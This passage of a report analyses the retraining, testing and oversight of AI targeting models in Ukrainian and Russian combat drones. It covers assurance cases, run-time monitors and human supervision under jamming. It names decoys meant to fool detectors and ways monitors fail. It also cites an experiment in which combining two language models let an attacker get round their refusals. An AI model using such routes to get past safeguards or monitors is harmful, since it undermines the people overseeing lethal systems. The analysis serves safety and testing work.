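Regression testing is the check that old abilities have survived. Comparing total scores is not enough. If the old model is right about 850 of 1,000 test pictures and the new one about 870, the new model may have corrected 30 mistakes and made 10 new ones, or it may have corrected 120 and made 100. With 100 new mistakes, crews will find that the software fails in many situations where they had learned to trust it. The evidence of any improvement is also weaker. If c is the number of corrected mistakes and b the number of new ones, statisticians calculate

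z = (c − b) / √(c + b)

and usually treat a value above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. Here z is 3.2 for 30 corrections and 10 new mistakes, but only 1.3 for 120 corrections and 100 new mistakes.

The Avengers team keeps a separate set of test pictures that does not overlap with the training material. CSIS reports that, for a particular tank, the set includes other colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. Such a set gradually becomes less useful if a company keeps using it to choose between versions of a model. For example, if 20 models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the best score on the same 400 pictures will typically be about 84 per cent by luck alone.

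UNIAN reported that one company's manager said the rate of false results during training was under 5 per cent. UNIAN counts both false detections and missed targets as false results, so the figure may combine the two. It did not report how many civilian objects the pictures contained.

If the new version passes, the company loads it onto the weapon's computer. A category on the training platform, such as tanks, becomes an option in the weapon's menu. When a soldier selects it, the drone searches for targets of that type by itself. Drones already in storage keep the old version until somebody updates them. Meanwhile, Russian troops may notice that drones are hitting their trucks again and try something else. Drone designs in Ukraine reportedly change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact*.

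Few timings for the cycle are public, and those in the table come from different products.

| Step | Who does it | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Drone crews | The length of the flight |
| Selection | Analysts, with software that ranks the streams | Live, for streamed video |
| Labelling | Volunteers, companies and the Avengers team | No published figure |
| Retraining | Companies | About a week to collect examples, for the acoustic network Zvook |
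| Regression testing | Companies | No published figure |
| Release | Companies and military units | Several weeks to a month to fit ZIR's kit to a new type of drone |
| Enemy response | Opposing troops and designers | About six weeks between drone designs |

The missing figure for regression testing matters most for reliability, because without it nobody outside the companies can tell whether a quick release was tested efficiently or barely tested.

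### What Ukraine shares and on what terms

On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that allies could train their models on Ukrainian battlefield data. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* quotes him describing millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. His English post, which Antena 3 (2026) reproduced, mentions only "thousands of missions". Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that foreign companies and governments had asked for the data because models need it to recognise the shapes and behaviour of people and machines in battle.

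The training platform is called Avengers Labs, or Avengers AI Labs in British announcements. Sources give different figures for its size. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* gives five million labelled frames, Channel 24 more than six million objects, and UNIAN more than five million videos. The first two figures are compatible, since one frame can contain several objects. UNIAN probably mistook frames for videos.

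Frames from one flight resemble one another, so five million of them contain much less variety than five million separate photographs. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much less:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number from each flight, and ρ measures how alike frames from the same flight are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than frames from different flights and 1 if they are identical. If the five million frames came from 50,000 flights, m would be 100. With ρ at 0.5, the collection would be worth about 99,000 independent frames.

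Ukraina.ru, a Russian state outlet hostile to the project, makes a similar objection in *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026). It calculates that the frames would amount to only about 46 hours if they came from continuous video. It concedes that the same number of carefully chosen frames would be a colossal resource, since COCO, a standard civilian dataset, has about 330,000 images. Ukraine does not seem to have published how it selected the frames, so outsiders can't tell which description fits better.

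About 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform. Britain became the first foreign country to gain access, under an agreement it signed with Ukraine on 24 August 2026. A month later, the British Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Denmark has since joined, according to Ukraina.ru. The data is free, but UNIAN reports that companies must give the Ukrainian army licences for any software they develop with it.

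Foreign companies cannot download the footage and must train their models inside a closed computer system. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. But when a model mistakes a wooden dummy for a howitzer, an engineer needs to examine the frames that caused the error. Ukraina.ru argues that this will be slow and laborious in a closed system. The argument is reasonable, whatever the outlet's motives.

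A second Ukrainian platform, Brave1 Dataroom, supplies pictures of aerial targets and mostly serves developers of interceptor drones. Service members collect the material, and companies use it to train, test and validate their models, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 companies have access, and the collection covers different weather, times of day and sensors, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

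The American data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence has licensed far more footage. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the company would use 500,000 hours to train models for drone swarms. At 30 frames a second, that is 54 billion frames, more than 10,000 times as many as Avengers Labs has labelled. But most detectors learn only from labelled pictures, so the value of the footage depends on how many frames people can afford to label and how well they choose them.

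### Russia's local alternative

Ukraine gathers footage from the whole front and lets many companies train models on it. The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt designed its Mushtra-E system to retrain recognition models where the drones are based, using only footage from the user's own aircraft. According to CSIS, the system automatically takes in new pictures, validates them, retrains the models and installs the updated models. It has separate versions for permanent airbases with large drones, tactical units in the field and air force headquarters, and an army can link them in a network. Kronshtadt developed it with a state aviation institute that also maintains its own training database.

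Whether a national collection or a single base gathers enough examples faster depends on how widespread a change is. Suppose a model needs 300 examples of the new netting. Ukraine's detection system processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, so if the netting appears in one stream in 200, the ministry will collect 300 examples in about 18 days. At the same frequency, a single base that makes 50 flights a day would need more than three years. But if troops use the netting only near that base, and it appears in half of the base's flights, the base will have 300 examples in 12 days. Those pictures might be too rare in a national collection for anyone to notice.

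Local retraining also keeps sensitive pictures with the user and makes shared failures less likely, because an error in one base's model does not automatically spread to the others. But it produces many different versions, each of which needs its own regression tests. Automation adds another risk if the system uses its own detections as labels. It would then label every truck it had missed as background, and each round of retraining would make it more likely to miss the next one. Mushtra-E accepts only "trusted" data, but a picture from a trusted drone can still have a wrong label.

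This comparison covers designs, because no results from Mushtra-E are public. CSIS found no public confirmation that Kronshtadt's operational drones or its operators' workstations currently use AI software, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. There is more evidence of retraining from Russian companies whose drones are used heavily. ZALA Aero appears to have retrained the Lancet's networks on larger and better image collections that probably show many types of Western equipment. The V2U's developers reportedly change its code almost weekly, though not every code change involves retraining a network.

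### Skydio's radio and Zvook's microphones

Some failures can be fixed only with new hardware. Skydio's X2, the American reconnaissance drone that performed badly under Russian jamming in 2022, used fixed radio frequencies, a problem that more footage could not have solved. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a new drone, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without satellite signals. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, according to CSIS.

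Skydio told CSIS that it had warned about the X2's weakness in advance. If so, the company knew about the fault before combat exposed it, but the failures in combat made it much harder to ignore because they damaged Skydio's reputation with Ukrainian troops. The X10D mainly serves commercial and public-safety customers, so it was not purely a response to the war either. CSIS gives no loss rates for the two models, so the size of the improvement is unknown, and the number of drones shipped is only weak evidence of it.

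Zvook could adapt much faster because its task was recognition. The network's software separates the sounds of possible aerial threats from those of cars, birds and people, then classifies the threats by type. When Russia introduces a new drone or missile, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model. The team then updates all the listening stations remotely.

That week covers only data collection. Training and testing take more time, and until the update arrives the stations may miss the new weapon or misidentify it. A remote update also sends any mistake in the new model to every station at once.

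Zvook's task is easier in several ways than a camera drone's. Its stations survive each encounter and can record the same type of weapon again the following night. Radar or wreckage can often confirm what flew past. An attack drone usually films a truck only once, from one direction, and is destroyed before anyone can check what the truck was.

### Failures that leave no video

The loss of video from attack drones can make them look far more successful than they are. Consider a unit that makes 100 flights. In 40 of them the video cuts out and the drone misses. In the other 60 the video is complete, and 45 of those drones hit their targets. The footage shows 45 hits in 60 flights, a success rate of 75 per cent. The true rate is 45 hits in 100 flights, or 45 per cent. In general,

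true rate = v · h + (1 − v) · u

where v is the share of flights with complete video, h is the hit rate in those flights and u is the hit rate in the rest. Here the calculation is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45.

A real unit often does not know u, the share of lost flights that hit their targets. Some may have hit, because a drone with terminal guidance can still hit after its video link fails. If the unit knows nothing about the 40 lost flights, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent.

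The missing video also misleads developers about what to fix. If they eliminated every cause of the 15 recorded misses, every recorded drone would hit its target, but the true hit rate would rise only to 60 per cent because the 40 unrecorded failures would continue. Better recording can also make an unchanged weapon look worse. If a new radio preserved the video from 20 of the 40 unrecorded flights, and those drones still missed, the hit rate in the footage would fall from 75 to 56 per cent.

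Video is most likely to fail near well-protected targets, where developers have the most to learn. In August 2026 ForUa reported that some Russian attack drones now carried equipment that jams the video of Ukrainian interceptors as they approach. The footage from such an interception stops just before it would show whether the interceptor succeeded. A dataset built from surviving video therefore contains too many easy approaches and gives a model few difficult ones to train on.

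### Labels, civilians and decoys

Even complete footage may not show what an object was. Ukraine has more than two million hours of combat drone video, but much of it comes from cheap analogue cameras, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, which summarises a Kyiv Independent investigation. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that models trained on such footage can tell a tank from a person but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Labelling more of this footage won't solve the problem if the labellers can't see the difference either.

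Wrong labels also distort tests. If 3 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a flawless model will appear to be wrong 3 per cent of the time, while a model that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes will get a perfect score. Ukraina.ru points out that a systematic labelling error in a shared dataset would pass to every company that trains on it. Drones from competing manufacturers could then attack the same kind of harmless object, and buying from several suppliers would not prevent this.

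Uncertainty about what is in the footage also affects the ministry's claim that its software detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in DELTA's video. Calculating that percentage requires a total number of targets, and the ministry presumably used its analysts' count. Suppose 100 vehicles are present. Analysts find 80 of them, and the software finds 56 of those 80, which is 70 per cent. The remaining 20 are probably the best hidden, and if the software finds only four of them, its true detection rate is 60 per cent. The ministry also gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many harmless objects the software flags to find that many targets.

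Harmless objects are probably scarce in the training data. The ministry's list of what Avengers Labs covers includes tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, but no civilians or civilian vehicles. Some will appear unlabelled in the background, but many civilians have left the areas where military drones fly most, and DELTA's ranking software gives quiet streams low priority. A model tested on this footage has few chances to mistake a school bus for a military truck, so a low count of false detections at the front is poor evidence of how it would perform over a town. Developers can fill part of the gap with other data. ZIR's software, which has classes for civilian cars and minivans, learned from open-source data.

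Footage also goes out of date. A tank filmed in 2022 may look different from the same model in 2026, after its crew has added cages and nets. Older pictures are still worth keeping, to prevent the model from forgetting what it learned from them and because crews sometimes remove the additions. But if old pictures greatly outnumber recent ones, a model can do well in training yet perform badly on the vehicles now in use.

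Some of what drones film is meant to deceive them. In November 2026, UNN reported that Russian troops were building false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. Earlier that year, Russia fitted imitation air-to-air missiles to some of its Shahed attack drones to intimidate Ukrainian aircrews and attract interceptors, according to Digi24's *Rusia folosește drone-momeală pentru a induce în eroare apărarea ucraineană*.

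Decoys like these can cause errors in models later trained on the footage. If labellers mistake a mannequin for a soldier, the model will learn that mannequins are targets. If they correctly label it as a decoy, the model may learn to ignore any human figure that doesn't move, including a real soldier in hiding. Synthetic pictures can supply some missing examples, as they did for camouflage in the TNO experiments, but only of tricks somebody has already thought of.

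### From one front to another

Britain and Denmark hope to use Ukrainian data in weapons that may be used elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well a model trained on Ukrainian footage performs in another climate, city or war, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. Ukraine's own roadside-camera models became much less useful when the front moved within the country, and all 35 landmine detectors trained on Italian pictures did worse in the United States.

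Some of what a model learns should transfer, because many armies use Soviet-designed vehicles and a T-72 tank has the same basic shape everywhere. Experience in labelling images and in testing and updating models is also useful to any army, even if the images themselves are not.

A tank's shape doesn't show which side it belongs to. India's army has T-90s, so a model that treats every T-90 as hostile would endanger Indian troops. Ukraine and Russia already use many of the same vehicles. An army that adopts a model from another war has to decide again which of the model's classes are targets, and may find that recognising the type of vehicle is no longer enough to identify an enemy.

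A change of climate affects both the background and the sensor. Most of the Ukrainian footage shows fields, tree lines, villages and, for part of the year, snow. In a hot desert, the ground can be as warm as a vehicle, so the contrast a thermal detector relies on may disappear. In an experiment by Eker and colleagues, adding real thermal images from the new surroundings roughly doubled a detector's score there, which suggests that even a large general collection needs local images as well.

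In cities, walls and parked cars hide parts of vehicles. Cities also have many more civilians, so a larger share of the vehicles that a detector flags will be civilian.

The camera can affect a model's accuracy as much as the location can. Ukraina.ru argues that a model trained on blurred, compressed video from cheap drones may lose accuracy on the expensive cameras that NATO armies use. CSIS reports that a manufacturer can ask Avengers Labs for footage that matches its drone's camera, altitude and resolution, which can reduce this problem. But Avengers Labs can supply only what Ukrainian drones have filmed, so a company with an entirely new sensor would have to collect at least some pictures itself. Ukraina.ru also warns that a model may perform well on the platform's powerful computers but lose accuracy when engineers compress it to fit a cheap onboard chip. A company should therefore test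 the compressed model on the chip that the drone will carry.

Britain is considering using the Avengers Labs data for target identification and decision support, a defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. The first British project to reach a trial instead detects intruders at a military base. It uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The government suggests that airports and prisons could use it too. A false alarm would only send a guard to check a fence, but the trial will still need to measure false alarms locally, because soil, traffic and intruders' behaviour at a British base differ from those at the front.

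Ukraine could use its own footage to learn a good deal about how well a model transfers to new conditions. Its labelling rules cover season, so the ministry could train a model on every picture except those taken in winter and then test it on the winter pictures. It could do the same with one region or one type of camera. A large drop in accuracy would be a strong warning against using the model farther away. If the drop were small, that would only slightly raise confidence that the model would work in a desert. Foreign partners may find it harder to test by region, because anonymising the footage could remove the locations.

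### When retraining keeps up with the enemy

How much a quick update helps depends on how long the enemy keeps using the tactic that made it necessary. Let T be that time, and let D be the delay between the tactic's first appearance and the arrival of retrained drones. If D is shorter than T, the model is up to date for this share of the period:

share of time up to date = 1 − D / T

If D is at least as long as T, each update arrives after the enemy has changed tactics again. The table is based on the assumption that the enemy changes tactics every six weeks and that drones hit 60 per cent of their targets with an up-to-date model and 30 per cent without one.

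| Delay | Share of time up to date | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 83% | 55% |
| 3 weeks | 50% | 45% |
| 5 weeks | 17% | 35% |
| 6 weeks or more | 0% | 30% |

Cutting the delay from three weeks to one raises the average hit rate by 10 percentage points. If the enemy changed tactics only every six months, the same cut would raise it by about two points, and the company might do better to spend those two weeks on testing.

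Retraining keeps up best with common changes because they provide more examples. Netting that appears in one DELTA stream in 200 produces about 500 examples a month, while a change that appears in one stream in 10,000 produces about ten. Retraining also works better when a change takes the enemy a long time to make. To evade Zvook, Russia would have to alter how a whole class of weapon sounds, which probably takes much longer than a week. But troops can set up a mannequin in minutes, so they can introduce new decoys faster than anyone can collect and label pictures of the old ones.

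If developers rely too heavily on their most recent footage, the retrained model will suit only the last battle. For example, if an enemy uses netting every other month and developers train each version only on the previous month's pictures, no version will have trained on the conditions it meets. Keeping older pictures in the training set solves this problem, but it does not protect against a tactic the enemy is using for the first time.

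Ukraine's partners face longer delays than its own companies. They receive the footage late, and Ukraina.ru reports that front-line developers make changes weekly while NATO approval procedures take months or years. A British company's model will probably be out of date on tactics that last only a few weeks by the time a soldier uses it. The footage will still be useful for learning things that change slowly, such as the basic shapes of vehicles and the way cheap cameras distort them.

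Updating models quickly also leaves less time for regression testing, and every retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model does. If a hurried update makes terminal guidance lose its target more often, the usual result is a wasted drone, and the crew can go back to the old version. But a hurried update to a model that selects its own targets could make it attack a kind of vehicle that the previous version correctly left alone.

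## Testing, built-in limits and human supervision

An army that retrains its drones every few weeks cannot repeat all its testing each time. It can work out which claims about a drone still hold after retraining, and build in limits that work even when the recognition software is wrong. Most armies also rely on a person to step in, which is difficult when the enemy jams the link or many drones attack at once.

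### An assurance case for one drone

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a version for the U.S. Department of Defense, where most of them work. Their top claim is always that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve what its users intend without unacceptable risk, for as long as they use it. They chose "unacceptable" because no system is free of risk.

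An imaginary drone searches for its own targets, but its users may send it only against armoured vehicles, only inside a square two kilometres wide, and only for ten minutes. The top claim in its assurance case is that the drone will keep to all three conditions and attack only lawful targets. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the assurance case divides it into smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What the argument takes for granted |
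|---|---|---|
| The drone carries the software version that testers approved | A check of the stored software before launch | Nobody changes it afterwards |
| It attacks nothing after ten minutes | Timer tests, some with the main computer frozen | The timer can stop an attack by itself |
| It attacks nothing outside the square | Position errors measured on test flights | Errors at the front are no larger |
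| It attacks only armoured vehicles | Results on vehicles it should leave alone | Vehicles in the square look like those in the tests |
| Every armoured vehicle in the square is a lawful target | Reconnaissance before launch | Nothing changes before or during the ten minutes |

The claims about the software version and the timer are easy to support because engineers can check them by conventional means and the results don't depend on the weather. Even a poor clock, wrong by one part in 10,000, would be off by only 0.06 seconds after ten minutes.

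The claim about the area needs a safety margin because the drone's estimate of its position can be wrong. In the German navigation competition, the typical error without map correction reached 53 metres on flights of about a kilometre. If the software forbids the outer 100 metres of the square, the drone can use 81 per cent of the area. If the position might be wrong by 200 metres, the margin has to be 200 metres wide, and the usable share falls to 64 per cent.

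Suppose testers then show the drone about 3,000 civilian vehicles and it attacks none. This supports an error rate below 0.1 per cent, but only for vehicles like those 3,000. If the test contained no combine harvesters and the square contains one, the result is little help in predicting whether the drone will attack it. More testing can cover more cases, but no test can include everything that might appear at the front.

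Even with a perfect detector, a drone set to attack armoured vehicles would attack an armoured army ambulance, a captured vehicle with friendly soldiers inside, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. The detector would correctly recognise all three as armoured vehicles.

All five claims must also be true together. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75 per cent.

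Writing the claims down in one place helps expose gaps between specialists' checks. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts and a security team that tests its software for familiar weaknesses. Neither asks whether someone could manipulate the camera's input to make the robot do something dangerous. In this drone's assurance case, that possibility would undermine the claim about armoured vehicles, so whoever defends that claim has to address it.

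Kapusta and colleagues also make assurance depend on continued checks. The claim that the drone attacks only armoured vehicles should lapse when a company retrains the model, the season changes, or crews report a new kind of decoy. Otherwise an army could still cite a successful summer test in winter.

### A review of 240 testing practices

Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026) and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on. They concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. A developer can therefore meet every formal testing requirement without showing how the system will behave in service, because the argument from the evidence to the claims fails even when the evidence is sound and the claims are clear.

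The review covers software agents that help headquarters plan and allocate forces. These agents pursue a goal over many steps, choose which sources to consult, remember earlier sessions and hand tasks to other agents. The review explicitly excludes classical machine learning, which presumably includes the small vision networks on drones. Its findings therefore apply to drones only where they have the same weakness for some other reason.

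| What testers assume | Why agents weaken it | Does it hold for a drone with a fixed network? |
|---|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each | An agent can put together new sequences of actions | Mostly: a drone can search, track, attack or break off |
| They can specify the inputs | An agent chooses its own sources | No: the enemy influences what the camera sees |
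| The system's connections stay fixed | Agents can gain new tools and partners | Mostly, except in flocks |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early variation affects every later step | Partly: the network is stable, but flights share weather and light |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory changes without an update | No: the battlefield changes without an update |
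| The goal stays fixed | Agents can reorder their goals | Mostly: the list of target types does not change in flight |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents act on one another's unpredictable outputs | No, especially in flocks |
| A person can understand the system and step in in time | Agents are opaque and fast | Not when jamming cuts the link or time is short |

Drones are easier to test than agents in several of these respects. A company can freeze a drone's network so that the same picture always gives the same answer, and can list nearly everything the drone can do. This advantage would disappear if the drone kept learning during its missions. Lundgren and Wood argue that almost certainly no one could ever adequately test such a weapon. Developers in Ukraine retrain their models between flights, so each version at least stays the same long enough to test.

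Requiring new tests only after a software update isn't enough for either agents or drones, because their test results can become invalid without one. An agent can change through what it remembers while its version number stays the same. A drone's network doesn't change in this way, but new netting on enemy trucks can suddenly invalidate last month's results. Richard and colleagues suggest giving evidence an expiry condition and making a named person or body responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and both ideas would work for drones.

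Combining reliable parts can also create failures in drones, although the failure rates measured in language models do not carry over. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with less than 3 per cent of an attacker's unsafe requests, but 43 per cent of attempts succeeded when the attacker combined the two. On a drone, a detector might rarely mislabel a vehicle and a tracker might rarely lose one. But if the tracker switches to the next vehicle and the guidance software never runs the detector again, the drone will attack a vehicle that the detector would have rejected.

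The review concludes that the published evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. If testing methods mature, testers could still justify narrower claims: that a system works within a defined mission, that each step it takes is correct, that it obeys certain rules while running, or that its results vary only by a known amount.

This conclusion applies at least as well to drones, because it does not depend on anything peculiar to agents. The statistics of testing require fixed conditions, which a narrow claim provides. Checking each step is also useful for drones. If a drone locks on to a tractor, loses it and then hits a tank, a strike log will record a success, while a record of each step would show that it nearly attacked the tractor.

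The review provides no direct evidence about any weapon, because Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how agents work instead of testing agents in military use. They also had no access to classified methods. They took the idea of a defined mission partly from driverless cars, whose makers can list road types, weather and speeds in advance. They warn that a battlefield is much harder to specify because an enemy is trying to change it. This warning applies equally to drones.

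### Limits that work when recognition fails

Some limits restrict what a drone can do even if its neural network is wrong about everything it sees.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks beyond the boundary | Mistakes inside it, and errors in the drone's position |
| Time | A search that continues long after the last reconnaissance | Mistakes before the time runs out |
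| Target type | Attacks on objects that the software correctly identifies as something else | Objects it misidentifies, and friendly vehicles of the permitted type |
| Independent run-time check | Actions that break a measurable rule | Rules about things that no sensor can measure |
| Safe response to lost contact | A search for new targets when nobody can intervene | Changes around the target already chosen |

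An area limit can keep a drone away from a town, but it doesn't help the drone distinguish soldiers from civilians inside the boundary. It is most useful when the people who draw the boundary choose an area where few civilians are likely to be present.

A time limit reduces the number of mistakes without improving the detector. Let a be the number of civilian vehicles that enter the area per hour, t the length of the search in hours, and f the share of them that the drone wrongly attacks. If only passing vehicles are at risk, then

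expected wrongful attacks per mission = a · t · f

If one civilian vehicle enters the area every two hours and the drone wrongly attacks 2 per cent of those it meets, 10,000 ten-minute missions would lead to about 17 wrongful attacks. Hour-long missions would lead to 100. If a van were also parked in the area throughout each mission, it would add 200 wrongful attacks, 12 times as many as the traffic entering during ten-minute missions. Operators would therefore still need to find out who is already in the area, even when the search is short.

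A restriction on target type depends on the drone recognizing targets correctly. A drone restricted to attacking tanks will still attack a tractor that its detector labels as a tank. A separate measurement can catch some of these errors. For example, a size check could reject a car mislabeled as a tank, but a bus or a combine harvester would pass.

A run-time monitor is a program that watches the main software and blocks forbidden actions. Richard and colleagues describe one design in which engineers prove before use that a set of rules is sound. The monitor then only has to compare each proposed action with the rules, which takes little computing power.

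*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a trial of such monitors on a robotic arm for catching space debris. The arm had 20 formal requirements, on matters such as collisions and grip force. When the researchers deliberately introduced faults, the monitors detected them. In another project, a monitor checked whether a ceiling-mounted robot in a simulated warehouse kept the required distance from a human worker.

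Sensors can measure force and distance. The rule "Do not attack civilians" is much harder to monitor because no sensor can measure whether someone is a civilian. The monitor would need a second recognition model, which would also make errors.

A monitor also shouldn't fail for the same reasons as the software it checks. Suppose that without a monitor, a navigation error would lead to an attack outside the permitted area once in 1,000 missions, and that the monitor misses one violation in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, such an attack happens once in 100,000 missions. If the monitor relies on the same wrong position as the navigation software, the attack still happens once in 1,000 missions.

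Monitors can also stop good attacks. If a monitor checks 30 frames a second and each frame has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, it will abort 26 per cent of ten-second approaches. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the drone breaks off, but a real violation will then last longer.

The drone also needs a safe response to lost contact. The same workshop report describes an inspection drone for underground mines that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. Its developers studied hazards such as hitting a wall or starting a fire, then tested the response in a laboratory and in simulation.

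An attack drone cannot simply copy this, because jamming is common at the front and a drone that went home at every interruption would be useless against the best-protected targets. A more practical rule, building on the Pentagon's 2012 requirement, would let a drone that is out of contact finish an attack on a target a person has chosen, but not choose another. If it lost that target, it would have to break off. The rule doesn't protect a family that walks up to the target after the link fails, and a drone that breaks off must still come down somewhere with its explosive charge.

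### Supervision under jamming, speed and numbers

A supervisor is useful only if they understand what the weapon is doing and have the authority and time to stop it. If they supervise by radio, they also need a working link. Jamming breaks that link, so supervision fails in the same situations that onboard guidance is designed for. Jamming then stops any attack that needs the supervisor's approval and lets other attacks go ahead unsupervised. A fibre-optic cable can keep the supervisor connected, but it limits where the drone can fly.

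Even with a perfect link, a drone's speed leaves its supervisor little time to intervene. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to reach a target 500 metres away. With a delay of two to three seconds, the supervisor has about 15 seconds to notice a mistake and react. From 200 metres, the supervisor has between four and five seconds.

Supervision gets harder as the number of drones grows. Suppose ten drones each find a target within the same minute, and a careful check takes 15 seconds. One person can check only four targets in that minute, so the other six drones have to wait, break off, or attack without a careful check.

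Richard and colleagues summarise decades of research on people who supervise automated systems, including ships and vehicles. The time available is one of the best predictors of whether someone takes over successfully, and it often matters more than experience. Greater automation improves routine work but makes people slower to notice a failure and worse at recovering from it. People also pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable, so an excellent record can make them less likely to catch a rare mistake. Most of this research predates AI agents, so it applies to drones more directly than the rest of the review does.

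A person may also approve nearly everything out of habit. Suppose software makes 1,000 requests to attack, of which 20 are for the wrong object. A careful operator rejects 16 of the 20, while a careless one rejects two. If both approve every correct request, their overall approval rates are 98.4 and 99.8 per cent. These rates are close, but the careful operator allows four attacks on the wrong object and the careless one allows 18.

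Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. An army could learn more by secretly mixing wrong targets into exercises and counting how many its operators catch. Having a human in the crew does not show how many wrong targets that person would catch in combat. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had full control of the launch and still acted on the software's mistake.

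### Approving a target or an area

People use "human control" to describe two different decisions. In one, an operator looks at a particular vehicle and approves an attack on it. In the other, a commander authorises attacks on a type of target within a given area and period, and software chooses the individual targets. The hypothetical drone with the ten-minute limit works the second way.

An operator who must approve each target can reject a tractor that the software has labelled as a tank. A commander who authorises an area doesn't see the individual targets, so has to judge in advance who might be there and how often the software makes mistakes.

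Authorising an area is not necessarily reckless. Commanders already do it with artillery, and shells can't tell one vehicle from another. Where an army would otherwise fire rockets, a drone that attacks mostly tanks might harm fewer civilians. But this applies only if the drone replaces the rockets. It could harm more civilians if its apparent precision persuades commanders to attack places they would never have shelled.

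An operator needs a communications link to approve individual targets, whereas a commander can authorise an area before launch and needs no further contact. Armies that expect heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to prefer area authorisation, although it gives them less chance to correct a mistake.

### The American rules

In the US, Directive 3000.09 requires the military to test the hardware and software of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators and commanders must have training and doctrine that explain what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The system's controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators".

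The Directive also requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If a weapon can't do this, it must end the attack or request further instructions from the operator. These rules in effect require some of the limits described above.

The U.S. Department of Defense also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapon systems twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Terminal guidance normally doesn't need this senior approval, because the Directive treats it as semi-autonomous. Every new weapon needs a legal review.

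An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if substantial changes take it outside the scope of the original approval. These can be changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the countermeasures its users expect from the enemy. The list sensibly covers changes on the battlefield as well as in the software. But the rule is hard to apply to a model that a company retrains every week. Reviews could not keep up if every retraining counted as substantial, but if none did, 50 small updates could turn the weapon into something quite different from the one officials approved.

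Outsiders can't see how officials handle this. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since passed a law with provisions on legal reviews and on notifying Congress when the department waives the rules, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

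The rules may soon change. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon until early September to update the Directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no new version seems to have appeared. Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked how the department would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

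A U.S. Senate committee has approved detailed provisions on autonomous weapons, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Delay as a danger

Military leaders who want faster approval argue that waiting also leads to deaths. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials must reuse earlier test results where another part of the government has already approved the same use, and grant temporary approvals when tests show low or manageable risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days.

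The argument is strong when a base is under drone attack and a tested defence has not yet been approved. The memo does not authorise breaches of the law or compromises to public safety, according to a department statement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. But the memo covers only defences against drones. A weapon that shoots at objects in the sky over a base will encounter fewer civilians than one that searches for vehicles on a road, so the same shortcuts would be riskier for attack drones.

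The memo also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This saves time if the system hasn't changed, but it leaves officials to decide whether a retrained model counts as a material change.

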